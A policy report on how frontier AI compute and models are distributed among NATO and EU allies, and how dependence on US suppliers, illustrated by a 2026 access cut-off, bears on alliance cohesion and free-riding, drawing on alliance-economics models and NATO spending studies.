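# Frontier AI capacity inside alliances and its effect on cohesion

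## Alliances, frontier AI and what cohesion means

Most Western states have promised to defend one another through the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), the European Union (EU) or both. The United States leads NATO and is not in the EU. Its companies own most of the strongest artificial intelligence (AI) models and most of the computing power behind them, so other allies use the strongest AI largely on American terms, which can change within hours. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the American developer Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two of its models. The company announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that it was switching both off for every customer.

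The effect of this dependence on an alliance is debatable. Some allies may be content to let the United States bear the cost, while others may come to resent the arrangement, look for other suppliers, or bargain for a share. Allies have faced similar imbalances in nuclear weapons, satellite navigation and airliners.

### What NATO and the EU commit their members to

NATO describes itself as a defensive alliance of 32 countries from Europe and North America. Its best-known promise is in Article 5 of its founding text, *The North Atlantic Treaty* (1949). Members treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all, and each then takes "such action as it deems necessary", including the use of force, so each government decides for itself how much help to send. Three less famous articles matter as much for AI. Article 3 commits members to build up their capacity to resist attack, individually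 and by helping one another. Article 4 obliges them to consult whenever any of them believes its territory, independence or security is under threat. Article 9 creates a council on which every member sits.

The EU's 27 members share a market, a budget and a large body of law, but Agosti (2025) points out that the EU was not conceived as a military alliance and has not become one. Since 2009, however, Article 42(7) of the Treaty on European Union has obliged members to aid any member that suffers armed aggression on its territory "by all the means in their power". This wording is stronger than NATO's. The article also protects the special policies of neutral members and leaves NATO as the foundation of defence for the states that belong to it. France is the only state to have invoked it, after the Paris terrorist attacks of November 2015. According to the EU's diplomatic service in *Article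 42(7) TEU* (2022), the help France received let it reinforce a domestic operation of about 10,000 soldiers.

The EU clause has none of the detailed operational plans that support NATO's Article 5, according to Al-Monitor (2026). In April 2026 EU leaders asked the European Commission to draft a blueprint for using the clause, Reuters reported in *EU to prepare blueprint for mutual assistance pact, amid NATO doubts* (2026).

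The EU and NATO have 23 members in common, according to the Council of the EU's *EU-NATO cooperation*. Nine states belong only to NATO: Albania, Canada, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. Four belong only to the EU: Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025). The Parliament Magazine's *EU's defence push puts its neutral members in tough spot* explains that neutrality laws keep Austria, Ireland and Malta out of military alliances. Cyprus stays out of NATO because of its unresolved conflict with Türkiye, which could veto its entry.

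The United States leads NATO because of its military strength, not because the treaty gives it that role. It has the largest armed forces in the alliance and supplies most of its nuclear deterrent, and an American officer has held the top military command in Europe since 1951. The only special task the treaty gives Washington is to receive the accession papers of new members and the notices of departing ones. The EU admits only European states, so the United States takes part in NATO's decisions but has no seat in the EU's. This makes the EU the natural place for any European attempt to replace an American technology, especially because it can pass laws that bind companies and spend a common budget on industry.

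Neither treaty obliges an ally to share a technology or keep selling one. The closest provisions are in the NATO treaty. Article 2 commits members to try to remove conflict from their economic policies. A government could invoke Article 4 if it judged that losing an AI system endangered its security, but this would entitle it to little more than a meeting with its allies.

### Models, compute and weights

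A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Building one takes a great deal of compute, the computing power of specialised AI chips. Developers need compute both to train the model and to run it each time somebody uses it. Analysts usually measure compute in H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing power of one H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia.

Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Control of the weights therefore determines who depends on whom. Most leading American companies keep their weights private and sell hosted access, in which users send requests over a network to a model running in a data centre and receive only its replies. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight.

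The owner of a hosted model can end access without any physical act against the user, because every request passes through the owner's system, which can refuse one account, one country or everybody. A government that wants to cut off a foreign ministry only has to order the owner to do it. The usual legal tool is an export control, a law under which a government decides which foreigners may receive a technology. In June 2026 a single letter was enough to make Anthropic shut down access to Mythos, and a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

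The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of AI risks, stresses that nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. People can also run published weights on their own machines, which makes them attractive to a government worried about a cut-off, but they have two drawbacks. First, AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, has consistently found in its own tests that the most capable models are ones whose weights the developer keeps private. The *International AI Safety Report* put the lead of such models at under a year on prominent tests. Second, weights are useless without chips, which also fall under export controls. A country that has downloaded a model no longer depends on the developer for access to it, but may still need another supplier's hardware when its chips wear out.

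A middle course is for the owner to install its private model on the customer's own chips under contract. How much independence this gives the customer depends mainly on whether the model needs a connection to its owner to keep working, and on who provides repairs and updates.

### Four senses of "where capacity sits"

Capacity means the chips, models and skills a country can use to build or run frontier AI. It is hard to say which country has it. When people say that a country "has" some amount of compute, they may mean that the chips are on its soil, that one of its firms owns them, that its law binds the owner, or that its people are allowed to use the models. Each of these can be true of a different country.

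In a hypothetical case, a Dutch company runs a data centre outside Tampere, Finland, and owns its chips. An American corporation owns the Dutch company. The only customer is the Polish defence ministry, whose staff use an AI model hosted there under a long contract.

Finland can inspect the building, tax it and cut its power. The Dutch company decides who rents the chips and collects the rent. The United States can order the parent corporation to stop the service, and the parent can instruct its subsidiary. Polish officials can use the model until somebody else stops them. A census of chips by territory would credit the whole site to Finland, although no Finn may log in. If the Dutch government told the company to keep serving Poland while Washington told the parent to stop, the company would face two contrary orders, and no map would settle which one it obeyed. (The model itself may belong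 to yet another firm, in which case that firm's home government has a switch too.)

The arrangement in Tampere is realistic. International law recognises both claims involved, since a state may claim authority over what happens on its territory and over its own nationals and companies when they act abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States and records the nationality of each operator, meaning the company that runs the site or sells cloud services from it. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the investment value. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share of value was 56%. Operators from the host country had a confirmed 11% of value.

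The result therefore depends a good deal on how one counts. Richardson and colleagues started from an outside estimate that 54% of the world's compute is in the United States, then added 48% of the remaining 46%. This put about 76% of world compute potentially within reach of American law. The figure is rough because it treats money invested as a measure of compute, the data stop in the third quarter of 2024, and public information on Chinese sites is thin, which probably inflates the American share. The team also found no operator for 36% of the value, which could hide more American firms. They add that a legal claim is not the same as control, which depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments.

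Some of these claims already have practical effect. The US CLOUD Act compels American providers to disclose data in their control wherever they store it, according to Tech Policy Press. In June 2025, Microsoft France's legal director could not guarantee to the French Senate under oath that French citizens' data would never reach US authorities without French consent, the House of Lords Library reports. American companies now sell "sovereign" products meant to ease such worries. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, surveyed offerings from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud arm and OpenAI. It concluded that they increase local control but often rearrange the dependence instead of ending it. Even a site with a local owner and operator can still be exposed to American law through its chips. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project whose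 chips they could identify.

The June 2026 order depended only on the fourth sense. It covered foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees, regardless of where the chips were.

### Five signs of cohesion

Cohesion here means how far allies keep contributing, consulting, deciding together and trusting one another. Nobody can observe it directly, and unless it is tied to signs an outsider can check, the word tends to mean only that allies are on good terms. This report uses five such signs, three of which come from the NATO treaty.

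Contributions come first because Article 3 calls for them. Allies contribute money, troops, staff and, for AI, chips and data. Burden-sharing is how they divide these contributions, and NATO governments have quarrelled over it for most of the alliance's history.

Consultation, the subject of Article 4, can be judged by whether an ally hears of a decision while it can still change it. Some governments are trying to build new channels for this. In September 2026 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen proposed a procedure, modelled on Article 4, that would let any EU member summon all 27 governments over sabotage or a cyberattack, as Martin (2026) reported in *EU chief wants joint response to cyberattacks, sabotage*.

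Joint decisions are a stricter test of cohesion than consultation, because allies can talk at length and then each do as they please. Allies meet this test when they adopt a common measure and carry it out.

The fourth sign is hedging, in which a country stays in the alliance while building or buying alternatives to the leading ally's technology. Contracts provide evidence of it. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, a commentary on the June events, mentions that France's domestic intelligence agency is dropping the American data company Palantir for a French firm, and that its German counterpart has also changed supplier. In Axios's *Trump puts allies on notice*, an executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere describes a similar mood among governments, saying they will work with the American system where they can and "build around what we can't".

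The last sign is public trust, measured by opinion surveys. It matters because voters choose the governments that pay for alliances, but it can differ from trust among professionals. The German Marshall Fund judged that trust between European and American cybersecurity specialists stayed strong through the June episode because of years of joint operations.

The five signs can conflict. In late June 2026, while the American restrictions were still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, a US-led effort to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals. They made this joint decision with Washington while European agencies were moving contracts away from American firms. Hedging is especially hard to interpret because an ally that builds its own AI may be preparing to leave, or it may be adding to the alliance's shared capacity, as Article 3 calls for. Distinguishing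 the two requires looking at the other signs.

The list deliberately leaves out friendly communiqués, because leaders of a strained alliance have as much reason to issue them as leaders of a healthy one, and perhaps more. NATO's *Joint statement* (2026) described the meeting between President Trump and NATO's Secretary General, Mark Rutte, in Florida on 25 November 2026 as "outstanding". Seven months earlier, doubts about the American commitment had led EU leaders to turn back to their own defence clause, and the statement is weak evidence that those doubts have gone.

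Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a healthy alliance issues a warm statement after 95% of its meetings and a strained alliance does so after 90%. A warm statement then barely shifts the odds towards health, by a factor of 95/90, or about 1.06. A meeting without one shifts the odds towards strain by 10/5, a factor of two. The absence of a warm statement is therefore much more informative than its presence. A government would not pay more for a domestic supplier, or send troops, just for the sake of appearances.

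### Free-riding, resentment, sharing, and four questions

A state free-rides when it contributes less than it would alone because it also benefits from an ally's effort. Identifying free-riding therefore requires a comparison with what the state would have done if its ally had made no effort, which nobody can observe. A European state with few AI chips may be free-riding on American investment, or it may have few chips regardless because it lacks cheap electricity, capital or engineers. Low spending alone is not enough to distinguish these cases.

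Resentment is a grievance about the terms of dependence, held by officials or the public. A free-riding ally finds the dependence convenient, whereas a resentful ally wants different terms or a way out and may spend heavily to get one. Free-riding should therefore show up as low contributions with little hedging, and resentment as falling trust and new suppliers. A country can show both if its treasury welcomes the savings while its voters dislike the resulting dependence.

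A shared-access arrangement is a set of agreed terms on which allies use a capability that one of them holds or that they build together. Such terms can be generous and still leave one government with the switch, so it helps to put the same four questions to every case, old or new:

1. Who holds the capability?
2. Who pays for it?
3. Who can stop its use?
4. What happened to cohesion?

The first question needs the four senses of location, since "the Americans hold it" could refer to where the capacity is, who owns it, whose law governs it or who may use it. The second and third questions belong together because paying for something and being able to stop it are separate powers, and much of the quarrelling between allies starts when a government pays for something it cannot stop.

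The fourth question is the hardest to answer because alliances rarely suffer one shock at a time. When EU leaders turned to their mutual assistance clause in April 2026, Reuters attributed the move to Trump's threats to seize Greenland from Denmark and his anger that NATO had not backed the American war with Iran. Neither had to do with AI, and both came before the June order. A drop in trust measured in July 2026 could come from either of these or from the order.

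## Which allies have the computing power and the models

The United States hosts about three-quarters of the world's AI compute, and Europe about a twentieth. These shares are estimates, because no public register of AI chips exists. Most of the estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that has counted compute by the location of known clusters, by customs records of chip arrivals, and by which companies bought the chips.

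### Three counts of compute

A cluster is a group of AI chips on one campus, big enough to train a large model. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists about 500 clusters from 2019 to early 2025, drawn from company announcements, news reports and existing rankings. It counts clusters with at least 1% of the computing power of the largest one running when they opened. In March 2025 the largest was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, so a research machine with 1,500 H100s opening that month would not have counted. The American clusters totaled 850,000 H100-equivalents, the Chinese ones 110,000 and the EU's 50,000. Epoch AI put the American share at about three-quarters and the Chinese share at 15% as of May 2025. The EU's share was under 5%.

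Pilz and colleagues estimate that they found only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. They found about half of Meta's clusters and none of Apple's. Governments publicise their machines more readily than companies do, so the data may overstate the share held by countries whose largest systems are government-owned. The EU's total is also so small that finding one more cluster there as large as the 24,576-chip system Meta opened in 2024 would have raised it by half.

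The newer count uses trade records of chips leaving Taiwan. These records cover most advanced AI chips because nearly all of them go there for packaging, the stage that joins the processor to its memory. By this method, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* places 72% of the compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries, from Japan and Germany to the Gulf states. The American share is rising and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, as the Taiwanese journalist 何 reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026).

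Customs records may not show when a chip is re-exported. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with smuggling.

The third count is by owner, regardless of location, and is based on chipmakers' accounts, company disclosures and analysts' estimates. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had about a quarter of the world total, or roughly 5 million H100-equivalents (*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026).

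| Count | Period | United States | China | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known clusters, by location | Spring 2025 | About 75% | About 15% | Misses 80–90% of capacity |
| Chip imports, by destination | 2022 to 2026 | 72% | About 10% | Onward shipments are hard to see |
| Chip purchases, by owner | End of 2025 | 71% for five firms | Just over 5% | Ignores location and smuggled chips |

### Why the counts disagree

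The American figures are similar partly by coincidence. The ownership figure includes data centres that the five firms run abroad but omits other American owners, such as the cloud company CoreWeave, so the full American-owned share must be higher than 71%.

China's share varies much more, from 5% to 15%, and a good part of the variation comes from the unit of measurement. Some AI chips are relatively better at higher-precision calculations and others at lower-precision ones. In the cluster census, China's total is 21% of the American total at 16-bit precision but only 13% in H100-equivalents, which Pilz and colleagues based mainly on 8-bit performance. Chinese chips also use more electricity for the same work, so China has about 11.5% of world compute in gigawatts but around 5% in H100-equivalents, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project about Europe's future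 in AI.

Smuggling accounts for much of the rest. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, within a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The ownership count excludes these chips. Including them would raise China's share from just over 5% to between 8% and 10%, close to the import figure. A Federal Reserve (2026) note treats the Chinese cluster data as a lower bound.

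Europe's share varies less with precision because Europeans and Americans buy the same chips. The EU's total in the cluster census is about 6% of the US total at either precision.

These figures go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that new capacity doubles every nine months, so the totals from spring 2025 now cover only a small part of the stock. Newer lists of sites are still incomplete. According to Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three* (2026), Epoch AI's list of data centres in July 2026 had more than 60 very large sites, some still under construction, but these represented only about 27% of the world's compute.

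None of the counts shows who may use the chips. The data centre outside Tampere would count as Finnish by location and as Dutch or American by ownership, and its Polish user would not appear. Similarly, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, but OpenAI rents nearly all of them, so the ownership data list them under cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle.

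### The spread among allies

Europe 2031 keeps a database of European AI data centres of at least 10 megawatts, both running and announced. It estimates that Europe, including Britain and Norway, has roughly 5% of world compute, down from 6% or 7% in early 2025. The share may already be lower. The project puts world capacity at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026, increasing by a factor of around 2.2 a year, which would make about 66 gigawatts by December. It expects Europe to have about 2 gigawatts by then, or 3% of the total.

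The database includes some announced sites that companies may never build, and it misses sites that are not yet public. It also leaves out ordinary cloud data centres, which hold some AI chips.

Europe produces about 25% of world output, so its share of compute is at most a fifth of its share of the economy. Output is only a rough yardstick, because a German manufacturer can use a model running in Virginia. Europeans may use less AI than Americans, or they may rely more on computers abroad. The gap does suggest that if Europeans use AI heavily, most of that use runs outside Europe.

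Within Europe, AI compute sits mostly in the Nordic countries, which have plenty of hydropower. On an index of cloud computing, the United States scores 100, Britain 18, Germany 16, Canada 10, Japan 9 and France 7, according to MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter that draws on the Federal Reserve and other sources. The index covers all cloud services, so it is a poor guide to where AI chips are. Ordinary cloud services tend to sit near their customers, while operators training a model can put the chips wherever electricity is cheap. As a result, the allies with the most AI compute per head do not have the largest armies or economies.

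Epoch AI's 2025 list included a planned one-gigawatt campus in France with about 500,000 chips, due in 2028, and named the French developer Mistral as its user. Europe 2031 projects that France will have the largest share of European compute by 2031.

Several large allies have very little AI computing power. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), found that Australia, Italy and South Korea have no major publicly known AI cluster in operation. It also found that all of Europe's major reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one American site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Allies may have smaller clusters that are not publicly known, since a company can rent out a few thousand chips without announcing it. A hidden cluster on the scale of New Carlisle is much less likely,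 because such a site needs as much electricity as a city.

A single company can now have about as much AI computing power as the whole EU. Pilz and colleagues think true national totals are five to ten times their counts, which would give the EU 250,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents in March 2025. OpenAI had about 386,000 in 2024.

### Developers outside the United States

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts notable AI models using a list that Epoch AI curates. The list includes models that advanced the state of the art, are historically important or are highly cited. In 2025 the United States produced 50 of these models, China 30 and South Korea 5. Canada, France and Britain produced one each, and no other European country produced any.

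South Korea shows that a country can develop AI models without hosting a famous computing cluster. LG AI Research, part of the electronics group LG, made four notable models in 2025, as many as China's DeepSeek.

The British figure can mislead because Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models, has its headquarters in London but its owner is in California. Much of Britain's AI talent works at DeepMind, but Stanford HAI credits the lab's work to Google in its tally of organisations. To guarantee its access to Gemini, the British government would have to negotiate with an American company subject to American export controls.

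The two allied developers usually considered as alternatives are Mistral, in Paris, which publishes the weights of many of its models, and Cohere, in Toronto, which sells mainly to businesses and governments. Neither is among the twenty most productive organisations that Stanford HAI lists for 2025, although the list leaves out some developers with one notable model. A government may still have good reasons to choose them, since tasks such as summarising documents or translating messages don't require the strongest model. A contract with Mistral also doesn't depend on a licence from Washington for the model, though it may depend on one for the chips that run it.

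It is harder to say how far behind they are. The count of notable models measures output rather than ability, so training compute is a rougher but more informative comparison. As of August 2026, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models, according to a dashboard by the writer Poleg. The dashboard splits a model equally among the countries behind it, and some of its figures are guesses because the leading American labs no longer disclose details of training. The *International AI Safety Report* puts private models less than a year ahead of the best downloadable model from any country. The models Mistral publishes are at least as far behind as that model, and may be further behind.

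American labs also hold models stronger than the ones they sell, so comparisons with public models understate how far allies are behind. In a hypothetical case where an allied developer is nine months behind the best public model, and the best internal model is four months ahead of the public one, the developer is thirteen months behind what the American lab's own researchers use every day. Those researchers can use the internal model to build the next one, which makes catching up harder.

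An ally with a good contract for every public model still cannot test unreleased models or prepare its networks against what those models can do. Stanford HAI describes unreleased models as open only to their developers or to select partners. Access therefore depends on whom the lab, or the American government, chooses to include, and an ally may not know that it has been left out.

### What allies hold in return

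American labs depend on allies too, because no American company can make a leading AI chip alone. American companies design most of these chips, but making the most advanced ones requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon using light of very short wavelength. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* shows that ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only supplier of these machines. It sells them to a handful of chipmakers, above all TSMC in Taiwan, which makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. TSMC also does the advanced packaging that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks as one of three critical inputs. Another is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor, which comes mostly from South Korean firms.

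The importance of that memory is clear in China, which has trouble buying it. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that its share could fall to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory.

The Washington think tank CNAS argues in *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) that chip production now limits how fast anyone can build AI data centres, and that new chip factories take years to build. It concludes that the shortage gives the United States more leverage over buyers. By the same reasoning, the shortage also gives ASML, TSMC and the Korean memory makers more leverage over the United States.

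But that leverage would be difficult to use. If the Dutch government stopped ASML's exports, chips already in American data centres would keep running and the effect would build up over months or years, whereas an American order can end an ally's access to a model in an afternoon. A Dutch embargo would also hit Taiwan first, since TSMC is the customer, and ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives Washington a say over their sale. So far, allies have mostly used their leverage together with the United States. IFP, an American policy institute, attributes China's chipmaking bottlenecks to American and allied export controls on equipment.

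The strongest bargaining assets also belong to different governments. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea are in neither NATO nor the EU, so neither organisation can offer Washington TSMC's factories or Korean memory chips in exchange for access to models. Among the members of the two organisations, the Netherlands has the strongest position.

Other allies have smaller holdings. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) maps these for 47 countries and territories, dividing the AI supply chain into 137 elements and recording where each supplier has its headquarters and where production takes place. Most European countries hold several positions in a few layers, while Japan holds a few in each of many layers. Swiss companies hold nine positions, but only one of the activities takes place in Switzerland, so the Swiss government could inspect or halt very little of this work on its own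 territory. Liu and Turobov also read 117 policy documents and found that a third of the elements appeared in none of them. Some governments may therefore hold useful positions that they have not thought to use in bargaining.

Hosting data centres is another possible source of influence. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that a country or bloc with even a single-digit share of world compute could do real harm if it could credibly take that share offline, much as oil exporters can. Europe has roughly such a share. But Richardson and colleagues found that nearly half of data-centre investment outside the United States is in sites run by American companies. Many of the customers are local, so a European government that switched off the sites would cut off its own hospitals and firms along with the American operator.

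## What alliance theory and NATO spending data say about free-riding

Europe has much less AI compute than the size of its economy would suggest, and free-riding is only one possible reason. Economists have studied the same kind of gap in military spending since the 1960s. Unlike researchers studying AI, they have decades of comparable budgets from governments that face a common enemy.

### The model of 1966

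In the early Cold War, most of the European allies spent a smaller share of their income on defence than the United States did, although they were closer to the Soviet army and less able to defend themselves. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, explained this by treating defence as a collective good. Once an alliance deters an attacker, every member is safer, and protecting one more member costs little. Each government pays the full cost of the forces it adds but gets only part of the benefit, so it adds fewer than would be best for the alliance as a whole.

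The same reasoning leads to unequal burdens. Suppose Big Atlantis has twice the population of Little Atlantis, with the same income per person and the same tastes, and provides twice as much defence. Both countries enjoy the same total protection, but another unit is worth twice as much to Big Atlantis and costs the same whichever country pays. Either Big Atlantis will want to add more or Little Atlantis will want to cut back, so the larger country ends up providing more than its proportional share of the defence.

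Olson and Zeckhauser allowed one exception to free-riding. In all-out war or extreme insecurity, a country may put everything it gains from an ally's help back into defence. Britain, for example, did not reduce its war effort between 1941 and 1944 as the United States mobilised.

### A worked example

Two allies have incomes of 100 and 20. Each divides its income W between private use and an effort q towards the shared good, and tries to make this product as large as possible:

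(W − q)^0.9 × (q + s·r)^0.1

Here r is the partner's effort, and s is the fraction of that effort that benefits the ally making the choice. The good is fully shared when s is 1, as in the 1966 model, and each ally has only what it makes for itself when s is 0. The exponent 0.1 means an ally on its own would spend 10% of its income.

The ally has made its best choice when one more unit of effort would gain it exactly as much as it costs, which happens when 0.9/(W − q) = 0.1/(q + s·r). Solving for q gives a simple rule:

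q = 0.1·W − 0.9·s·r

Each unit of useful help from the partner reduces the ally's own spending by 0.9 units, until the ally spends nothing.

| Part of the partner's effort that helps (s) | Large ally, income 100 | Small ally, income 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 (10%) | 2.0 (10%) |
| 0.1 | 9.9 (9.9%) | 1.1 (5.5%) |
| 1 | 10.0 (10%) | 0 |

With full sharing, the small ally's rule gives 2 − 9 = −7, so it spends nothing and the large ally pays for everything. A single country with an income of 120 would have spent 12, so the alliance also ends up with a sixth less of the good than it would collectively want. The small ally stops contributing long before sharing is complete, once s passes about 0.22.

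Olson and Zeckhauser suggested that a union of NATO's smaller members would help, and the rule shows why. If s is 1, five allies with incomes of 20 would each spend nothing alongside the large ally. Merged into one country with an income of 100, they would spend about 5.3. The large ally would cut its own spending from 10 to about 5.3, so the total would rise only from 10 to 10.5. On this reasoning, a common European budget for a fully shared good would mainly shift the burden from the large ally to Europe.

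The example leaves out prestige, jobs and lobbying. It also assumes that a small ally can buy a small amount of the good at the same unit price a large ally pays, which is a problem when the example is applied to AI.

### Benefits that an ally can keep for itself

Most weapons give their owner private benefits as well as deterring attacks on the whole alliance. From the late 1970s onwards, Todd Sandler and several co-authors developed a joint-product model in which one weapon yields both kinds of benefit. *Free-riding in alliances* (Plümper and Neumayer, 2015) summarises the model. A missile that deters the common enemy protects every ally, while an air-defence battery mostly protects the country around it, and its owner can decline to send it elsewhere. The larger the private share of the benefit, the less an ally can leave to others, whatever its size. If all the benefits were private,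 burdens would be proportional to income, as in the first row of the table.

Olson and Zeckhauser had already seen that countries contribute more to an alliance when doing so also brings them private benefits. Portugal mobilised troops to hold Angola, a purely national aim, and may have strengthened NATO as well. Olson and Zeckhauser drew the odd conclusion that a less united alliance may field larger forces, because members who distrust one another keep more troops for their own purposes.

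Plümper and Neumayer object that the type of weapon matters less than whether the allies' interests coincide. A leader with good defences of its own runs less risk by helping others, so protective weapons may make its promise more credible. This is a fair point about armies, because the leader would suffer if the enemy overran an ally, but it is weaker for AI models, which the leader can withdraw without losing territory.

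### Where frontier AI falls

The answer differs by the part of frontier AI in question.

| Part of frontier AI | Can its owner refuse an ally? | Does one user leave less for the rest? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes, for new sales | Yes |
| Hosted access | Yes, within hours | Yes, when chips are scarce |
| Private weights | Yes, until a copy leaves | No |
| Published weights | No | No, though users need chips |
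| Published research | No | No |
| Repairs to widely used software | Hardly, after release | No |

For the strongest models, s is probably low, and the supplier or its government sets it. This makes a threat to exclude an ally more credible than it is in defense. Olson and Zeckhauser argued that a large ally can't credibly threaten to leave a small one undefended, since the treaty already promises protection and a conquered ally would strengthen the enemy. No treaty promises access to a model, and a supplier that refuses an ally loses a customer but can resume sales the next day.

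Even a small risk of refusal should change what allies do. Suppose s is 0.3, so the small ally receives 3 units from the leader's effort of 10. That is more than the 2 it would have made alone, and it spends nothing. Now suppose it expects a one-in-ten chance of losing that help after it has fixed its budget. To get the best average outcome, it would spend 0.43, a little over 2% of its income. It would still free-ride, but it would also hedge by spending before anyone cut it off.

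The contrary case is strongest in cyber defence. If an American lab uses its best model to find a flaw in widely used software and the maker fixes it, every ally that installs the fix benefits. An attacker who breaks into one ally's ministry can also read what the others sent there, so the leader has a selfish reason to share defensive tools. Published research also benefits every ally. Allies will therefore probably contribute little to finding flaws and to published research, and more to guaranteed access.

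Low spending by allies on AI may not be free-riding. A European ministry usually pays for hosted access, and a paying customer is not a free-rider in the ordinary sense. The arrangement resembles a trade in private goods, which Olson and Zeckhauser noted would work just as well between enemies. However, a subscription does not guarantee that the service will continue, and allies have reason to worry about that.

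Scale is the other reason to doubt the comparison with defense spending. A government can buy a tenth as many tanks as the United States and get a tenth as much use from them, but a tenth of the cost of a frontier training run buys an older kind of model, which may be no better than one anyone can download. A small ally that can't reach the frontier alone may therefore not try, even with nobody to free-ride on. It would then gain from pooling money with others, and its small budget before pooling would be weak evidence of free-riding.

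The 1966 model and its joint-product successor together predict that, in the later cases, allies will spend more on their own capacity after a supplier shows it can refuse them, and will spend little where the benefits reach them anyway. If spending stays flat after a refusal, either the allies don't expect another one or the entry cost is too high.

### Sixty years of tests

Olson and Zeckhauser tested their model on 14 allies in 1964, when the United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence and Luxembourg 1.7%. The rank correlation between the size of an ally's economy and the share it spent on defence was 0.49 on a scale from −1 to 1, which chance alone would produce less than one time in twenty. Portugal was the main exception, with a tiny economy and the second-highest share, 7.7%. The correlation for 1960 was 0.635.

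NATO's shared infrastructure, such as pipelines and supply depots, provides better evidence. Allies divided those costs by agreed percentages, so a member that wanted one more pipeline paid only part of its price. Smaller economies then carried the heavier load relative to income, the reverse of the usual pattern, and Norway paid about seven times as much as the United States by that measure. Host countries also kept the facilities, which helps explain why they paid so much. NATO still divides some costs in this way. According to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026), the United States pays about 14.9% of the alliance's common funds, although it has about half of the allies' combined output. For AI, charging small allies a fixed percentage of the cost of every extra chip should therefore draw larger contributions from them than appealing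 to fairness.

The simple ranking test did not hold up well. Plümper and Neumayer report that when Sandler and John Forbes repeated it, they found a correlation of only 0.319 for 1960 and 0.099 for 1975. Olson and Zeckhauser had found twice the 1960 figure using other data, so any single coefficient from so few countries is weak evidence. Sandler and Forbes attributed the decline after 1967 to NATO's new strategy, which relied less on massive nuclear retaliation and so made more of the benefit private.

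Plümper and Neumayer raised a more basic objection. The United States has interests all over the world and Denmark does not, so the United States would spend a larger share of its income on defence even if nobody free-rode. They therefore compared growth in spending, not its level, for 12 smaller allies from 1956 to 1988. For each ally, they estimated how strongly its military budget responded to growth in American spending, and to growth in Soviet spending in the years when the Soviet Union was pulling ahead. They counted an ally as doing its part if the two responses added up to at least 1.

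Only Portugal clearly passed, with a score of 1.12. West Germany scored 0.63, but its result changed with the details of the model. Norway scored 0.51 and Britain −0.36. The correlation between an ally's output and its score was only 0.10, well within chance. Geography mattered more, as allies closer to Warsaw Pact territory free-rode less when Portugal was left out (correlation −0.72).

Their test can't distinguish an ally that spent a generous, constant amount every year from one that spent almost nothing, because both would score zero. Britain was giving up its empire during those years, so its low score may reflect withdrawal from overseas commitments.

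Other researchers model each member's budget as depending on its allies' spending, with more weight on neighbours. A negative effect means that a member cuts back when its neighbours spend more. George and Sandler (2018), in *Demand for military spending in NATO, 1968–2015*, found such free-riding in all three periods they examined. George and Sandler (2024), in *A spatial analysis of NATO burden sharing at the operational levels*, split the budgets by category for 1991 to 2022 and found the most free-riding in equipment and the least in personnel. This order makes sense, since an ally can plan to rely on another's aircraft more easily than on its soldiers. If AI behaves like other military equipment, it belongs in the category with the most free-riding. *Free Riding Reconsidered* (2023) objects that work of this kind had not properly accounted for how slowly budgets change and had never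 measured how large the effect is. Without that measurement, a statistically significant negative effect could still mean a small cut.

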